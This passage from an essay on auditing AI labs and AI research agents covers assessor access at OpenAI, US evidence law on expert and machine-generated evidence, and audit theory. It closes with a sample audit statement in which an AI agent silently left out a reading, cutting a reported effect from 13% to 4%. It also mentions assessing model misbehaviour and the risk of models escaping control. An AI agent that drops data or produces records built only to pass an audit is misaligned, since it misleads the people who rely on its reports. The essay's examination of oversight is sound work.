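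| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Results for released models, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own assessment | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Lessons from the work as it goes on | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

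OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company and will see results that the public cannot. Transluce can also take disputes about access to the committee. But the rule about internal-only models matters a great deal, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

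OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's terms require its staff to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

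Limits on an assessor's access can do more damage than redactions. A reader can see that a passage is missing, and METR could describe what Anthropic removed, but an assessor who never learns that a document exists can't ask for it or report that the company withheld it. Conversations with employees are one of the few ways to find out what to ask for.

AI companies do have trade secrets to protect, and in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), people familiar with the negotiations describe fears that assessors would carry them to a rival. One source added that the facts a company most wants to protect can also reveal how risky a model is. An outside arbiter could judge such conflicts, but at present the company usually decides.

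Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic doubt about calling this work auditing. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" was unusual because it included a number, and even then METR and Anthropic had to interpret uncertain evidence. For most safety claims, an assessor can report whether the company did the tests it describes, but not yet whether passing them means the model is safe.

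### How American courts separate method from conclusion

Judges also decide whether to let others rely on findings they cannot check. The US Supreme Court set out the modern approach in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. More than 30 published studies of patients had found no such effect. The families' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published studies. The lower courts had excluded their testimony because other scientists did not generally accept that approach.

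The Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test. A judge should consider whether the theory is testable and has been tested, whether it has gone through peer review, how often the method errs, what standards govern its use, and whether scientists accept it. The judge should focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". In 1995 the appeals court applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again, so the families still lost.

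Four years after *Daubert*, the Supreme Court qualified that separation in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different type of cancer. The Court accepted that a conclusion and a method "are not entirely distinct", and that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great. The mouse studies might have been flawless and still not have supported the experts' conclusion about Joiner.

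Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, it has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. These requirements roughly match the three conditions under which an audit supports a conclusion. An audit of the Cashmeran agent's log would help a party show that the facts were sufficient and the method was reliably applied. To show that the method itself is reliable, the party would need evidence such as the agent's success rate on similar chemicals.

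Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by submitting the agent's report without one. Under proposed Rule 707, a court could admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert only if it met Rule 702's requirements, provided that Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The proposed rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. A federal advisory committee voted in May 2025 to seek comments on the draft, with the Justice Department opposed. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

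Proposed Rule 707 is not in force. It still needs the approval of further judicial committees and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. Even then, a judge would have to assess a model's reliability without an expert witness whom the other side could cross-examine. The party offering the evidence may find it easier to call an expert.

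### Checking what is easy to check

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing tends to drift away from what people care about. An organisation's purpose, such as teaching well or making safe implants, is often hard to observe, so the organisation sets up procedures and records for the auditor to examine instead. Over time, staff put their effort into producing good records, or keep the records in order while the real work goes on separately. After a scandal, people usually demand more auditing, and few ask whether the earlier audits examined the right thing.

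PIP fits this description well. It maintained a quality system for TÜV to examine but filled implants with a different gel from the one it had declared. The same could happen faster with AI research systems. A laboratory that knows auditors will check for a registered protocol, a complete log and a matching report can build an agent that produces all three for every study, even when the study's question is badly chosen.

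The usual reply to Power is that audits change behaviour even if they miss a lot. Benjamin Olken tested this in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. He arranged for some villages to know in advance that the government would audit them, when the normal chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate what the materials had cost. The share of spending they could not account for was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit than in the other villages.

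Power could also cite parts of that study in support. Officials who expected an audit gave more of the paid work to their own relatives, which was harder for auditors to object to. Olken learned what the audits had achieved only because his engineers measured the roads themselves.

Deterrence also needs a real chance of detection. If auditors catch one fraud in ten, a penalty of more than ten times the gain still makes fraud unprofitable on average. Announced visits that never included the purchase records gave Mas little reason to worry. With an AI agent, any deterrent has to work on the people who build, run or sign for it. Accountability is also useful apart from deterrence. When a finding turns out to be wrong, a signed statement shows who checked what, so others can correct the right step and an injured person knows whom to ask.

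### Wording for a signed statement

A signatory can reduce the drift that Power described by stating what they examined, found and left out. The statement should also disclose who chose and paid the auditor, because readers who knew how Gujarat's old audit system worked would discount its auditors' reports. Disclosing a gap in the audit does not excuse it, however. After PIP, an auditor who never compared the purchases with the output would be unwise to rely on having admitted it.

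For a laboratory whose AI agent tested Cashmeran on cells, and whose auditor read the decisive steps and sampled the rest, the statement might be:

> I audited the record of this study, in which an AI agent tested whether Cashmeran changes the activity of one hormone receptor in human cells. The laboratory chose me and paid a fixed fee. It read a draft of this statement, and I attach its comments and the changes I made. I read all 150 steps I judged capable of changing the conclusion. I also read 59 steps of each of four routine types, drawn at random after the laboratory had sealed the log. I compared the plates in the report with the plate reader's own list and found none missing. The laboratory gave me everything I asked for, but I could not examine the AI model itself, which the vendor runs on its own servers. I found one departure from the protocol. The agent left out a reading of 60,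 which no rule in the protocol allowed. The report gives a 4% reduction in receptor activity, but with that reading included the reduction is 13%. I found no departures in the routine steps. Assuming I would have recognised any departure I read, I can state with 95% confidence, for each routine type, that fewer than 5% of the steps departed from the protocol. I did not repeat the experiment, and I have seen no evidence of how often this agent is right about similar chemicals. I make no statement about whether Cashmeran is safe or whether it interferes with hormones in people.
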